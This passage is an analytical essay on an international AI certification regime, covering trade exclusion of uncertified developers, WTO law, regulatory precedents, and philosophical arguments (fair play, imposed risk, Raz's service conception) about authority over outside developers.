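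Under the IAIO plan, however, a firm can't comply on its own. Suppose three firms share a home country and earn profits of $400m, $20m and nothing in participating markets. Compliance costs each firm $60m, and the regulator costs another $30m. If the government compares only the totals, it will weigh $420m in profit against $210m in costs and seek certification. The second and third firms would then have to meet standards that neither would have chosen to meet, which is how an import ban could reach D.

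If the largest firm were based elsewhere, however, the government would be comparing $20m with $150m, and would stay out. A firm in that country that was willing to pay for compliance could not get a certificate. Real governments also care about jobs, taxes and military power, so one that regards AI as essential to its security might stay out whatever the cost to its exporters.

### Four precedents

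In several other fields, governments have used trade, transport or finance to pressure outsiders. Four such regimes differ in what triggers the pressure and whether a single firm can escape it.

| Regime | Trigger | Treatment of outsiders | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | A state has not joined | Members ban trade with it in the chemicals, and imports of listed products that contain them | Every UN member had joined by 2009; members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals |
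| "No more favourable treatment" in shipping treaties | A ship from a non-member state enters a member's port | Inspectors apply the treaty's rules to the ship and can detain it | The share of inspections in European ports that led to detention fell from nearly 10 per cent in 2000 to under 4 per cent by the mid-2010s, for ships of all flags |
| American aviation safety ratings | The US regulator finds a country's oversight below international standards | The country's airlines cannot start or expand services to the United States | India regained its rating in 14 months, Mexico in 28, and Thailand in more than nine years |
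| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists | Assessors find serious gaps in a country's controls on money laundering | Banks treat listed countries with caution; for the worst, the FATF calls for extra checks or countermeasures | The share of countries with satisfactory rules rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022 |

The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for the IAIO, because its trade ban depends on what the exporter's government has done. Accounts of the treaty often cite the ban as a reason South Korea, which exported electronics and cars, joined in 1992. But the members also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and chemical companies had developed substitutes they wanted to sell, so nobody can say with much confidence how many countries would have joined without the ban. A government could also avoid the ban without joining, because the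 treaty allows members to exempt an outside state that meets the same limits and reports its data.

**Shipping** comes closer to what Norway could do by testing foreign models itself. A ship from a state that never joined the treaty can still trade if the ship itself meets the rules. Detentions have fallen, which suggests that ships improved, but in 2011 European inspectors also changed how they choose ships to inspect, so the rates before and after are hard to compare. Governments face separate pressure from the International Maritime Organization, which audits its member states. According to Trager and colleagues, if a state falls below key standards, other countries may detain its ships or refuse them entry.

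**Aviation** has almost no outsiders, since 193 countries belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The American ratings instead penalise members that do not meet ICAO standards. The three recovery times fit the compliance calculation, since Indian and Mexican airlines had valuable routes to the United States, whereas Thai Airways had ended its last American route shortly before Thailand lost its rating. Three cases don't prove much, though, and Thailand may have had more to fix.

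Trager and colleagues point out that the number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also became far more reliable over that period, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect of restricting routes.

The FATF can list any country, including one that had no part in writing its standards. Banks then do much of the enforcement. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being on the grey list, the milder of the FATF's two lists, reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

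However, the rise from 36 to 76 per cent measures adoption of the rules, not a reduction in money laundering. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess. A country could likewise pass an AI law to get its certificate and then license a lenient evaluator. The FATF tries to prevent such compliance on paper by also rating countries on eleven outcomes, and the IAIO would probably do something similar. But it would need a reliable way to tell good AI testing from bad, which does not exist yet.

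Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, with the main exception being treaties on trade and finance. That exception gives the IAIO some support, but a safety treaty that uses trade as a penalty is different from a trade treaty.

### How recognition agreements affect excluded exporters

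A recognition agreement can disadvantage outsiders without banning them, by denying them a certificate that participants share. Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in standards*, found that agreements on standards increase trade in manufactured goods between participants, but not necessarily with the rest of the world.

The result depends largely on rules of origin, which determine where a product counts as having been made. Under restrictive rules, a product from outside still has to satisfy each participating country separately. In Mattoo's example, a Brazilian orange can be sold throughout the EU once Portugal has admitted it, but a Brazilian engineer who qualifies in Portugal needs a new licence in every other EU country. C would need approval from each participating country under restrictive rules, but from only one without them.

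The detailed estimates come from an earlier version, Chen and Mattoo's *Regionalism in Standards* (2004). It covers imports among 42 countries, including 14 of the largest developing exporters, between 1986 and 2001. It measures how trade between two countries in a given industry changed after an agreement, allowing for changes in the exporter's output and the importer's demand. The table converts the estimates into percentages.

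| Type of agreement | Imports from excluded developed countries | Imports from excluded developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition with restrictive rules of origin | −28% | −39% |
| Recognition without them | +128% | +186% |
| Harmonisation, for each EU directive | +34% | −16% |

Harmonisation probably affects poorer exporters differently because the EU tended to set its common standards near the top of the range. Strict standards are more expensive for firms in developing countries to meet, and these firms gain less from selling to one large market. Their exports to countries that had to raise standards fell by 22 per cent.

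The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. When Chen and Mattoo allowed for changes over time in the relations between each pair of countries, the average loss to outsiders under restrictive rules rose from 38 to 51 per cent, and the average gain without such rules fell from 118 to 29 per cent. The study also covered only ten recognition agreements, five of each kind. One of the five without restrictive rules was the EU–US agreement, which is unlikely to have doubled outsiders' exports because it took effect only in late 1998 and left most of its sectors inactive.

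Mattoo recommends that rich countries avoid restrictive rules of origin and, when they harmonise, default to the less strict standard. An AI agreement could easily follow the first recommendation. The second makes sense for plugs and packaging, but a government would not want to have to prove that it needs a stricter standard that guards against pathogens.

### Import bans under WTO law

An import ban on uncertified countries would normally break WTO rules because it treats similar products differently depending on where they come from. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows exceptions for listed purposes, and a ban could qualify if it is necessary to protect human life or health. Governments also must not apply the ban in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use it as a disguised restriction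 on trade.

To decide whether a ban is necessary, WTO judges weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI controls would probably pass if they followed agreed international standards and were effective. But C's government could offer an obvious alternative, which is for participating states to test C's model and admit it if it passes.

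This argument has already succeeded once, in a dispute over shrimp. An American law of 1989 banned shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In *US–Shrimp* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the law served a legitimate purpose under Article XX, the conservation of an exhaustible natural resource, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly in several ways:

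- It required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, without considering whether other measures would suit their conditions.
- It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four that complained.
- It gave some Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants four months.
- It gave countries that applied for a certificate no formal chance to be heard.
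- It turned away shrimp caught with the required turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country.

The last objection is a serious problem for the IAIO, because participating states would exclude C's model even if it passed every test they use.

The United States kept the law but changed how it applied it. It began to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate an agreement, but did not have to conclude one. A group of states that wanted to ban uncertified AI would therefore be safer if it first offered talks to every affected country, gave them all similar time to adapt, and accepted different rules that worked equally well.

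It would also be safer if it admitted individual models from uncertified countries, as the United States came to do with shipments of turtle-safe shrimp. But this would weaken the pressure on governments. In the example of three firms in one country, the firm that earns $400m would get its own model approved. The government would then compare the remaining $20m with $150m in costs, and would have little reason to regulate the other two firms. Exempting countries that meet the standards without joining, as the Montreal Protocol allows, would keep more of the pressure on governments.

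For goods, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives some legal protection to bans based on international standards, and Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could write such standards. Standards written by a small founding group might not qualify as international. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to treat an agreement's standard as international because other countries could join only by invitation. The IAIO would have to be open to every WTO member from the start. The separate agreement on services, which probably covers online access to a model, contains similar exceptions and conditions.

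The WTO's treaties also have exceptions for essential security interests. But a WTO panel decided in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that a government is not the only judge of whether an emergency in international relations exists. A general worry about unsafe models might not be enough to justify using these exceptions.

WTO rulings are hard to enforce. The Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. *US–Shrimp* is likely to matter most to governments that want to be seen to follow the rules or that fear retaliation.

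### Whether anyone could detect the AI

Customs officers can identify the coolant in a refrigerator, but inspecting a chair wouldn't show them whether an AI model helped design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to adapt.

One comparison is with forestry, where each company that handles certified wood records where it came from. Developers can similarly mark digital files to show their origin. But a mark helps only if the developer adds it and nobody removes it, and the firms that most need watching have the least reason to cooperate.

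Governments could instead require importers to declare which models their suppliers used, and punish false declarations. Suppose a furniture exporter saves $2m by using an uncertified model, and inspectors catch one such firm in twenty. The expected fine exceeds the saving only if the fine is above $40m. A fine that large might deter a large manufacturer, but a small one could not pay it and might take the risk.

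The members of the Montreal Protocol faced the same difficulty. Manufacturers used ozone-depleting chemicals to clean circuit boards, but the cleaning left nothing in the finished product for an inspector to find. In 1993 the members decided that it was not feasible to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and they kept the ban on goods that did contain them.

An AI ban could do the same. It would cover access to an uncertified model, as well as products that run one, but not goods designed with its help. Access is fairly easy to police, since C has to advertise and take payments. Products are harder, because vendors can disguise D's open model, but an inspector could demand to see what a product runs on. The narrower ban would leave C some income from participating markets, through foreign manufacturers that use its model. That seems an acceptable drawback, because officials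 could enforce the rule.

Chips are easier to track than models, and withholding them could affect D even though D sells nothing abroad. D's model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so D would need about 6,400 of them for three months. That is more than six times the size at which the IAIO plan would require a data centre licence. Smuggling and domestic chip production would weaken the restriction. It would also come too late for existing models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

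### Whether exclusion would divide the world

Critics can also object that closing markets would create rival blocs. Closing markets worked to protect the ozone layer partly because no major power wanted to stay out of the agreement permanently. Trager and colleagues concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have more divergent interests in AI than they had in aviation or nuclear power.

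A rival bloc could cancel out the incentive to comply. Suppose C earns $400m in participating markets and $500m in a bloc that punishes firms for submitting to foreign inspection. Compliance would save the $400m but cost C $560m, so it would refuse. Such a bloc is plausible, since China adopted rules in 2021 that allow it to penalise companies for carrying out foreign sanctions against it. Each bloc might also relax its standards to attract developers from the other.

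Trager and colleagues reply that a small group can expand, and that having one may make a broad agreement easier to reach because the group's members could go ahead without the rest. They also suggest minimum rules worldwide and stricter ones among allies. Poorer countries could use the IAIO's monitoring service and would have seats on its board. There is a somewhat encouraging precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped to train Kyrgyzstan's officials after ICAO found a significant safety problem there in 2016.

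These replies are fairly convincing for countries that have no frontier developer and want to keep their access to foreign markets. Their main obstacle is cost, which other members can reduce. The replies are much less convincing for the United States or China, either of which has a large enough market and AI industry to stay out for years. If one did, participating states would have the most reason to close their markets, but its developers could survive without access to those markets.

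Separate blocs could still accept each other's evaluation results on narrow subjects, such as whether a model helps people make pathogens, since an outbreak would threaten them all. China's civil aviation law already takes a similar approach to foreign crew licences, recognising those issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

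## Whether reciprocity justifies authority over those who benefit

Participating states may be able to force a foreign developer to comply by closing their markets to it, but such pressure can work without being fair. To claim authority over an outsider, they need a reason why it ought to do what they require. One candidate is reciprocity, the idea that whoever gets something from others owes them something back. Authority based on reciprocity would be a right to direct a developer's conduct because recognition has been exchanged, or because the developer has received benefits.

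"Reciprocity" has several meanings, which support different claims. It can mean an exchange on equal terms, as when Norway accepts British certificates because Britain accepts Norwegian ones. This can justify claims between Norway and Britain, but not a claim on developer C, which sells access to a closed model from a country that took no part. Neither C nor its government has promised anything. At most, Norway can refuse to accept certificates from C's country unless that country accepts Norwegian ones.

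Reciprocity can also mean a fair return for a benefit. If C benefits from an arrangement that others maintain, perhaps it should share the burden. Only in this sense could reciprocity impose a duty on C that it never agreed to.

Finally, reciprocity can mean matching a refusal. If C's government rejects Norwegian test reports, Norway may reject reports from C's country. Brazil did something similar in April 2025, when it resumed requiring visas from Americans, Canadians and Australians because their countries require visas from Brazilians. Matching can justify withdrawing a favour, but it gave Brazil no say over what Americans do at home, and it would give Norway none over how C builds its models. It also tends to penalise the wrong party, since C may have welcomed every test that its government rejected. In AI, matching could also harm the state that does it, because Norway would be rejecting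 evidence about models its own residents use.

### Why participants can bind each other

Under mutual recognition, a host state such as Norway lets British officials decide which models are safe enough for Norwegians, who cannot vote those officials out. Nicolaidis and Shaffer, writing about trade in general, think such a transfer of authority can be legitimate because it is conditional. Governments can adjust how similar the two systems must be beforehand, how automatically a foreign approval opens the market, which activities it covers, and what guarantees remain afterwards. For instance, the medical device section of the EU–US agreement covered bandages and some other less risky products but excluded the riskiest class. An AI agreement could similarly begin with tests of factual accuracy and leave tests related to pathogens for later.

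Norway's consent is the first part of the justification. Its government agreed to the transfer, and voters can replace the government. But consent at signing can't cover every later change, and Britain might relax its tests or lose its best evaluators. Nicolaidis and Shaffer therefore stress continuing checks, in which regulators tell each other about changes and monitor each other's work. They distinguish trust, a belief about particular people, from confidence, which comes from knowing how the other system works. Monitoring lets regulators rely less on trust and more on confidence.

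A party can also withdraw if the checks fail. Until September 2001 the United States largely relied on foreign authorities to supervise the packing of shipping containers. It then stopped, and pressed other countries to sign treaties that let American customs agents work in their ports. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call withdrawal the "nuclear option", and warn that technology can make it impractical. Britain, for example, could hardly stop its residents from watching foreign satellite channels. Published model weights would create the same difficulty, because Norwegians would keep the copies they had downloaded.

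Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe consent and monitoring as together forming a chain of accountability. Norwegian citizens control Norwegian regulators, who monitor British regulators, who answer to British citizens. Developer B, which is based in a participating state but has refused to sign the participants' code, belongs to one of these publics. It can lobby its own government and challenge decisions in its own courts. B's government can therefore claim authority over B without appealing to reciprocity.

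Nobody in C's country is part of this chain, so the reasons that justify recognition among participants do not extend to C. If anything, they give C claims against the participants. Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that regulators should answer to the foreigners their decisions affect, for instance by announcing proposed standards, hearing foreigners' views and explaining why they refuse recognition. They also suggest that excluded countries could become "associate parties", taking part in meetings and evaluation missions until they are ready to join.

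### The argument from fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that people can owe each other obedience without having promised it. When people restrict their liberty in a joint enterprise, he wrote, they have a "right to a similar submission from those who have benefited by their submission". John Rawls developed the idea in 1964 under the name of fair play. Both wanted to explain why citizens should obey the law, although Rawls later decided that the principle could not do so. The philosopher A. John Simmons reproduces and critically examines both accounts in *Justification and Legitimacy*.

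None of these philosophers discussed AI. Extended to developers, the argument would run as follows:

1. Participating states and developers run a cooperative scheme that makes AI safer and cheaper to approve.
2. The scheme works because they accept burdens, such as paying for tests and delaying releases.
3. C benefits from the scheme.
4. Anyone who benefits from other people's restraint owes them similar restraint.
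5. C therefore owes the participants the same tests and delays.

The first premise combines testing and recognition, which produce different benefits. Testing makes models safer, and would do so even if Norway and Britain each insisted on their own tests. Recognition mainly saves developers the cost of repeating a test. If C benefits only because other companies' models are safer, it may owe something to those who test, but nothing for the recognition agreement. The distinction matters because the agreement might contain rules that do little for safety, such as a common format for applications.

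Rawls added that the scheme must be just, benefit everyone in it, and need the cooperation of nearly everyone. It must also be possible for a few people to enjoy the benefits without contributing.

Simmons rejects the condition that a scheme must need nearly everyone's cooperation. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to preserve water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members watered theirs. A member who waters anyway still takes unfair advantage of the others. Similarly, a developer that had joined a testing scheme could not excuse itself by showing that one untested model would make no difference. But Simmons is discussing a member of the community, and C has not joined any scheme. A passing motorist who washes a car with river water takes no advantage of the neighbours' restraint.

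Hart and Rawls also differ on what puts someone under an obligation. For Hart, having benefited is enough. *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, explains that people do not take on these duties voluntarily, and that the duties are justified because they make everyone equally free again. Suppose signatory A delays each new model by three months and C does not. Making C wait too would leave the two equally free, but so would ending A's delay. Equality alone therefore can't show that C should wait, and the argument still depends on the value of what C receives.

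For Rawls, fair play binds only a person who has *accepted* the benefits. The theologian John Courtney Murray, responding to Rawls in *The Problem of Mr. Rawls's Problem* (1964), took him to mean a voluntary act that continues in the intention to keep accepting them. On this reading, fair play is much closer to consent, and much less useful for justifying authority over an outsider that has accepted nothing.

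### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving one

Robert Nozick gave the best-known objection to Hart's version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that your neighbours find a public-address system, start a programme of entertainment, and assign each adult, including you, one day to run it. For 138 days you sometimes open your window and enjoy the music or a funny story. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up your day when it comes, because you never agreed to the programme and might prefer a free day to a year of entertainment.

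Simmons's distinction between receiving a benefit and accepting one helps explain this reaction. He describes a mad doctor who kidnaps someone and injects them with a drug that makes them stronger and more intelligent. The victim has clearly received a benefit but has not accepted it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* reports that Simmons contrasts "open" benefits, which people can hardly avoid, with "readily available" ones, which they get only by taking them. National defence is open, while an ambulance that comes when called is readily available. Taking a readily available benefit is a fairly clear case of acceptance. On Simmons's account, people can also accept open benefits, but only if they know how others produce them and what burdens they involve, and still want them on those terms.

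In the AI case, a recognised certificate is a readily available benefit, because C must ask a laboratory for one. A general rise in public trust is an open benefit, which C receives without asking. C may not know that the participants' tests caused the rise, and may not think the extra trust is worth the burdens of joining. C can also truthfully say that it enjoys this trust without having accepted it, much as Nozick's listener enjoyed the music.

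### Benefits that nobody can decline

This defence could excuse too many people. A citizen protected by an army, for example, could refuse to pay for it by saying that he never accepted the protection. Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, replies that people can owe a share of the cost of a public good merely because they receive it, if three conditions hold. The good must be worth what it costs the recipient, it must be something that people may be presumed to need for a satisfactory life, and the scheme must distribute its benefits and burdens fairly. His main example is physical security. The music in Nozick's example does not meet the second condition.

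Klosko tests the reply with a harder case. Beth will die without a new kidney but refuses one from a cooperative of organ donors, and the cooperative's doctors sedate her and operate anyway. She owes the cooperative nothing, although the kidney saved her life, because the doctors could have withheld it and the choice was hers. In a second version, Beth wants the kidney and knows the doctors will operate whatever she says. She refuses only to avoid the duty to donate later. Klosko thinks she does owe the cooperative her share in this case.

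The second version resembles public goods more closely. People who refuse national defence lose nothing, since the army protects them anyway, so their refusal is weak evidence of what they want. Klosko therefore proposes an "alternative test", in which people who say they reject a public good must be able to explain how they would manage without it. A pacifist who would accept the consequences of having no army might pass, but most people would not.

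The same questions apply to developers. Suppose C says that it wants no part of the trust that other companies' testing creates. If asked how it would manage without that trust, C could plausibly answer that it would rely on its own reputation, publish its own tests or accept lower sales. In any case, nobody needs higher sales for a satisfactory life, so this benefit fails Klosko's second condition.

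Protection from a man-made epidemic is much more like national defence. If participating developers prevent one by testing their models for help with pathogens, C's staff, owners and customers all benefit, and none of them could easily explain how they would cope without it. This seems the best case for applying fair play to an outsider.

The fair-play argument still faces two difficulties. First, a florist in C's country gets the same protection from epidemics but owes no model tests, since she has no model. She could pay a tax towards the scheme, but the argument was supposed to show that C must test. C differs from the florist because its model might help to cause an epidemic, and this would be a reason to test it even if C had gained nothing from anyone else's restraint. Second, if C already tests its model for help with pathogens as thoroughly as the participants test theirs, it has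 done its part in preventing epidemics, although it has signed nothing.

### Three ways a developer can gain

The reciprocity argument leads to different conclusions for a firm that uses a certificate, a firm that gains from public trust, and a firm that gains sales while its competitors wait. All three cases below extend the argument beyond what Hart, Rawls, Simmons or Klosko discussed.

C might have its model tested once in Britain and use the certificate to enter Norway and two other countries, which saves it $5.1m in the earlier example of four regimes. C has clearly accepted a benefit, since it asked for the certificate and knew what it was for. It resembles Klosko's neighbour who refuses to help dig a well and then comes to draw water. But the well belongs to the people who dug it, and they can set a price. If the participants offer certificates to anyone who pays the laboratory's fee,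 C meets their terms by paying it, and they have little ground to complain afterwards that the fee was too low.

They would have a stronger complaint if C exploited a gap in the terms, for example by getting one version of its model certified and selling a riskier one under the same name. But that would be deception, which is wrong whether or not C owes them anything for the certificate.

Next, suppose C sells only at home and never uses a certificate. After several years without a serious accident in the participating states, people in C's country come to trust AI more, and C earns an extra $0.5m a year. Following the participants' code would cost C $4m a year, eight times the benefit. C could not have accepted this exchange willingly in Simmons's sense, and the scheme also fails Klosko's first condition. The participants' success might even hurt C if customers learned to look for a certificate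 that C didn't have.

The third case seems the most unfair. A and the other signatories hold back a new kind of model for three months while evaluators test it. C releases a comparable model at once, advertises that customers need not wait, and takes $30m of business. This time C has actively sought the benefit, which exists only because the others waited.

However, the scheme was not meant to produce the $30m. In an ordinary case of fair play, those who do their share keep the benefit, as a neighbour who helps with the well still gets water. If C also waited three months, it would lose the extra sales, and nobody can owe restraint as a fair return for a benefit that the restraint would destroy. The $30m therefore measures how strongly C is tempted not to cooperate rather than how much it owes.

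People also don't usually think that a business owes anything to a competitor whose restraint benefits it. A shop that opens on Sundays may gain customers because the shop across the road closes for religious reasons, but it has no duty to close too. A's restraint is different because it is supposed to protect the public, and C's release may put the same public in danger. That danger is a serious objection to what C did, but the objection would apply equally if C had made no money.

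Developer D, which publishes its weights and sells nothing in participating states, gains even less. If other companies delay their open models, D may get more downloads and a better reputation. Like C's extra sales, this advantage would shrink or disappear if D delayed too.

### How much a fair return would be

Simmons suggests that people should bear burdens in proportion to the benefits they accept from a scheme. On that view, even if C owes something for using certificates, it would usually owe much less than full compliance.

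Suppose developers use shared certificates for forty models a year and save $5.1m on each. Keeping the laboratories reliable costs the participants $40m a year. C accounts for one of the forty models, so its share of that cost is $1m. Following the code would cost C another $4m a year, leaving it only $0.1m of its saving. Fair play is a much better reason for C to pay the $1m than to spend the $4m, since the certificate saves C money whether or not C follows the rest of the code.

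The laboratory could include the $1m in its fee. C would then pay because it wanted a certificate, and the participants would not have to prove that C owed them anything. Klosko himself observes that when providers can withhold a benefit, it often makes little difference whether a duty to pay for it comes from fairness or from consent.

Safety burdens are harder to divide. Simmons concedes that people can't share the burdens of some schemes unequally. A developer that gets a quarter of the usual benefit can't usefully run a quarter of a test of whether its model helps with pathogens. It could pay a quarter of the price towards someone else's tests, but its own model would remain untested. So a proportionate return might be fair to the participants without reducing the danger they care about.

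A third possibility is that C owes no tests or payments, but must not undercut companies that hold back. This could easily be the most expensive duty, though it looks like the lightest. In the example of the three-month delay, it would cost C $30m. The duty would also need a narrow definition, because C might charge less thanks to better engineers, which nobody could reasonably call unfair. At most, it might forbid C to release a comparable model untested while others are waiting. Even that would restrict competition between rivals, and could raise the antitrust problems associated with joint restraint.

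Under Rawls's condition that the scheme be just, C might owe nothing if the participants treat outsiders badly. Simmons thinks this condition is too broad. He argues that a person's obligation depends on whether the scheme offers that person a fair share, and that even someone with a small share may owe a small return. Suppose the participants charge C double the normal fee and reject reports from C's home laboratory while accepting worse ones from their own laboratories. C would have a strong case for owing less. A, which paid the normal fee, could not use C's mistreatment as an excuse to stop contributing, though A might have a duty to oppose it.

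Nicolaidis and Shaffer raise the related concern that poorer countries, even if an agreement later admits them, "merely receive" what others have created. If the original members chose standards that only wealthy developers can afford to meet, asking everyone to pay in proportion to their benefits would not make the scheme fair.

### Who could collect the debt

Even if C has a duty of fair play, Norway might not have the right to enforce it. In Hart's account, the rules of an enterprise may authorise officials to enforce them, but members owe obedience to one another, and the officials act on the members' behalf. C would owe its duty to those who bore the burdens, mainly A and the other signatories, along with the taxpayers who funded the laboratories. Some of them would be C's direct competitors, who would be poor judges of how much C had gained from their restraint.

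Hart thought that fairness could justify interfering with someone's freedom. Nozick disagreed, arguing that even a corrected version of Hart's principle of fair play would not permit others to force people to cooperate without their consent. Many real duties are not enforceable. Someone whose neighbour looked after her house for a month may owe him a favour, but he can't bill her for it or ask the police to make her return it.

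The participants can avoid this problem for certificates by refusing to issue one until C pays. They can't exclude C from public trust or protection from epidemics, so they would have to impose a tax, a fine or a ban. That requires jurisdiction over C and a better reason than the value of the benefits they gave it.

C may at least owe obedience to the laws of any country where it sells, though probably not for the same reason that citizens do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* points out that some theories explain only the duties people have as members of a political community, so the duties of foreigners may need a separate explanation, such as consent. Consent is a natural explanation when C chooses to sell in Norway on published terms, but it covers only C's business there, not models C sells only at home.

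There is also a difference between owing a fair share and owing obedience. Political philosophers usually think that a state has authority only if its commands create duties because the state issued them, whatever they happen to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Laura Valentini that consent can create such duties but fair play cannot. (Klosko rejects the requirement altogether, so he would not count this against fair play.)

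Suppose the participants decide next year to require every developer to keep copies of its training records in a participating state. A has agreed to follow the code as the participants amend it, so it has a reason to comply even if it thinks the new rule is pointless, but C has made no such agreement. To invoke fair play against C, the participants would have to show that the rule helps produce something C enjoys and that complying would be a fair return for it. They would have to show this again for each new rule, and C could reasonably ask for someone else to judge whether they had.

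## Whether outsiders can be bound without accepting anything

Fair play could not show that developer C must test its model, but the danger of the model may be enough on its own. The argument from imposed risk runs as follows:

1. Nobody may expose others to serious danger without adequate precautions.
2. A developer that releases a frontier model without knowing what it can do may expose people to serious danger, including people abroad.
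3. Those people have not agreed to the danger and can't judge it for themselves, so they may demand proof that the developer has taken adequate precautions.
4. An evaluation by a competent evaluator that several states share is a reasonable form of proof.
5. The developer therefore owes them such an evaluation, or proof that is just as good.

None of these steps requires the outsider to have signed anything or received a benefit. A driver has a duty to keep her brakes working, and she owes it even to pedestrians she has never met. Waldron (1993) makes a similar point in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* about the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship that French agents blew up in a New Zealand harbour in 1985, killing an activist. He writes that the bombing would have been wrong whether or not New Zealand had any legal institutions.

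### How much danger is enough

The first premise can't forbid every risk, since even a careful driver puts pedestrians in some danger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians benefit from driving too, since they ride in ambulances and buy food that arrives by lorry. A Norwegian who never uses C's model might still gain from medicines that others discover with it, but she gains very little from C releasing it three months early without a test.

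A rough calculation shows why it is often reasonable to demand a test. Suppose an evaluation costs $2m and catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, and C would not release a model that failed. An epidemic that killed a million people would do $5 trillion of harm if we value each life at $5m. The evaluation is then worth its price if the model would have more than about a one in 2.25 million chance of causing such an epidemic.

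This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to justify any test of any program. The participating states therefore need some evidence that the danger is real, and they have none for a chess program. The evidence could be, for example, a high score on a cheaper test or a comparison with models that evaluators already know to be dangerous.

Offering to compensate victims afterwards would not be an adequate substitute for C proving its case beforehand. C earns $2bn a year, so $5 trillion is 2,500 years of its revenue, and money cannot help people who have died. C also controls most of the evidence before release, which is another reason to expect C to provide the proof.

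### What recognition adds to the argument

Suppose a British laboratory catches 18 of the 20 dangerous models that reviewers send it. It would have caught the same 18 even if Norway and Canada had never agreed to accept its reports. Their agreement is some evidence that competent people have checked the laboratory, though the two governments may also have signed it for diplomatic reasons.

C's duty to take precautions depends on whether its model is dangerous. C would still have to take precautions with a dangerous model if the agreement ended tomorrow, and it would have nothing to prove if the model turned out to be harmless, however many states had signed. Recognition at most helps to show who is competent to judge the danger, and a laboratory in C's own country that also catches 18 of 20 offers equally good proof.

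International law makes a similar distinction for pollution. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their border river, the International Court of Justice said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. The court left each state to decide in its own law what the assessment must contain, so a state can owe its neighbours an assessment without having to meet their standards for it. The duty falls on states, however, and no court appears to have extended it to AI models.

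### When an evaluator may give orders

C may owe proof without anyone else having the right to decide what counts as proof. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how it could ever be justified to subject one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

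- People conform better to the reasons that apply to them if they try to follow the directives than if they don't.
- On the matter in question, it is more important to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.
- The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to those people.

C has a strong reason not to help cause an epidemic, but it also makes money from early releases, which may distort its judgement. Suppose C decides whether to release 100 models over the years, 20 of them dangerous. On its own judgement, it releases six of the dangerous models and all 80 harmless ones. If it follows the evaluator, it releases two dangerous models but wrongly delays four harmless ones. If each dangerous release does $500m of harm and each wrongful delay costs $30m, the total loss is $3bn when C relies on its own judgement and $1.12bn when it follows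 the evaluator. C should therefore follow the evaluator, even though it has not agreed to do so.

The result changes if C is unusually good at testing. If its staff would release only one dangerous model and delay no harmless ones, relying on their judgement costs $500m, and C does better alone. The evaluator would then have no authority over C, though it might still have authority over a careless competitor. Every developer will claim to be careful, so C would have to show its record to someone else.

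Under Raz's account, a legitimate directive replaces the subject's own weighing of reasons instead of adding another reason to weigh. If the evaluator tells C to wait, C can't object that it would lose $30m in sales, because the evaluator should already have considered such costs. Kirby explains that, for Raz, consent can make the difference in marginal cases but generally can't justify an authority that fails the other conditions.

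The conditions also limit what the evaluator may demand. C already has a reason to test for help with pathogens, but an order to rent servers from a Norwegian company would rest on a reason that only Norway has. On some questions, such as whether a model should make jokes about politicians, it may matter more that developers and users decide for themselves than that they decide well.

In 2006 Raz added that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to the people under it. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest otherwise, and Placani (2021) doubts that authorities can feasibly meet this condition. It is difficult for AI evaluators to meet because they have good reasons to keep their questions about pathogens secret. But an evaluator could publish how many dangerous models it caught in a blind trial without revealing any of its questions. If it refuses to do even that, C has little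 basis for believing that the evaluator's judgement is better than its own.

### The duty to support just institutions

John Rawls gave up fair play as a general explanation of why citizens should obey the law and turned to a natural duty instead. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that everyone has a duty "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us", whether or not they have promised anything or accepted any benefit. If a shared evaluation regime is just, perhaps C must comply with it for that reason alone.

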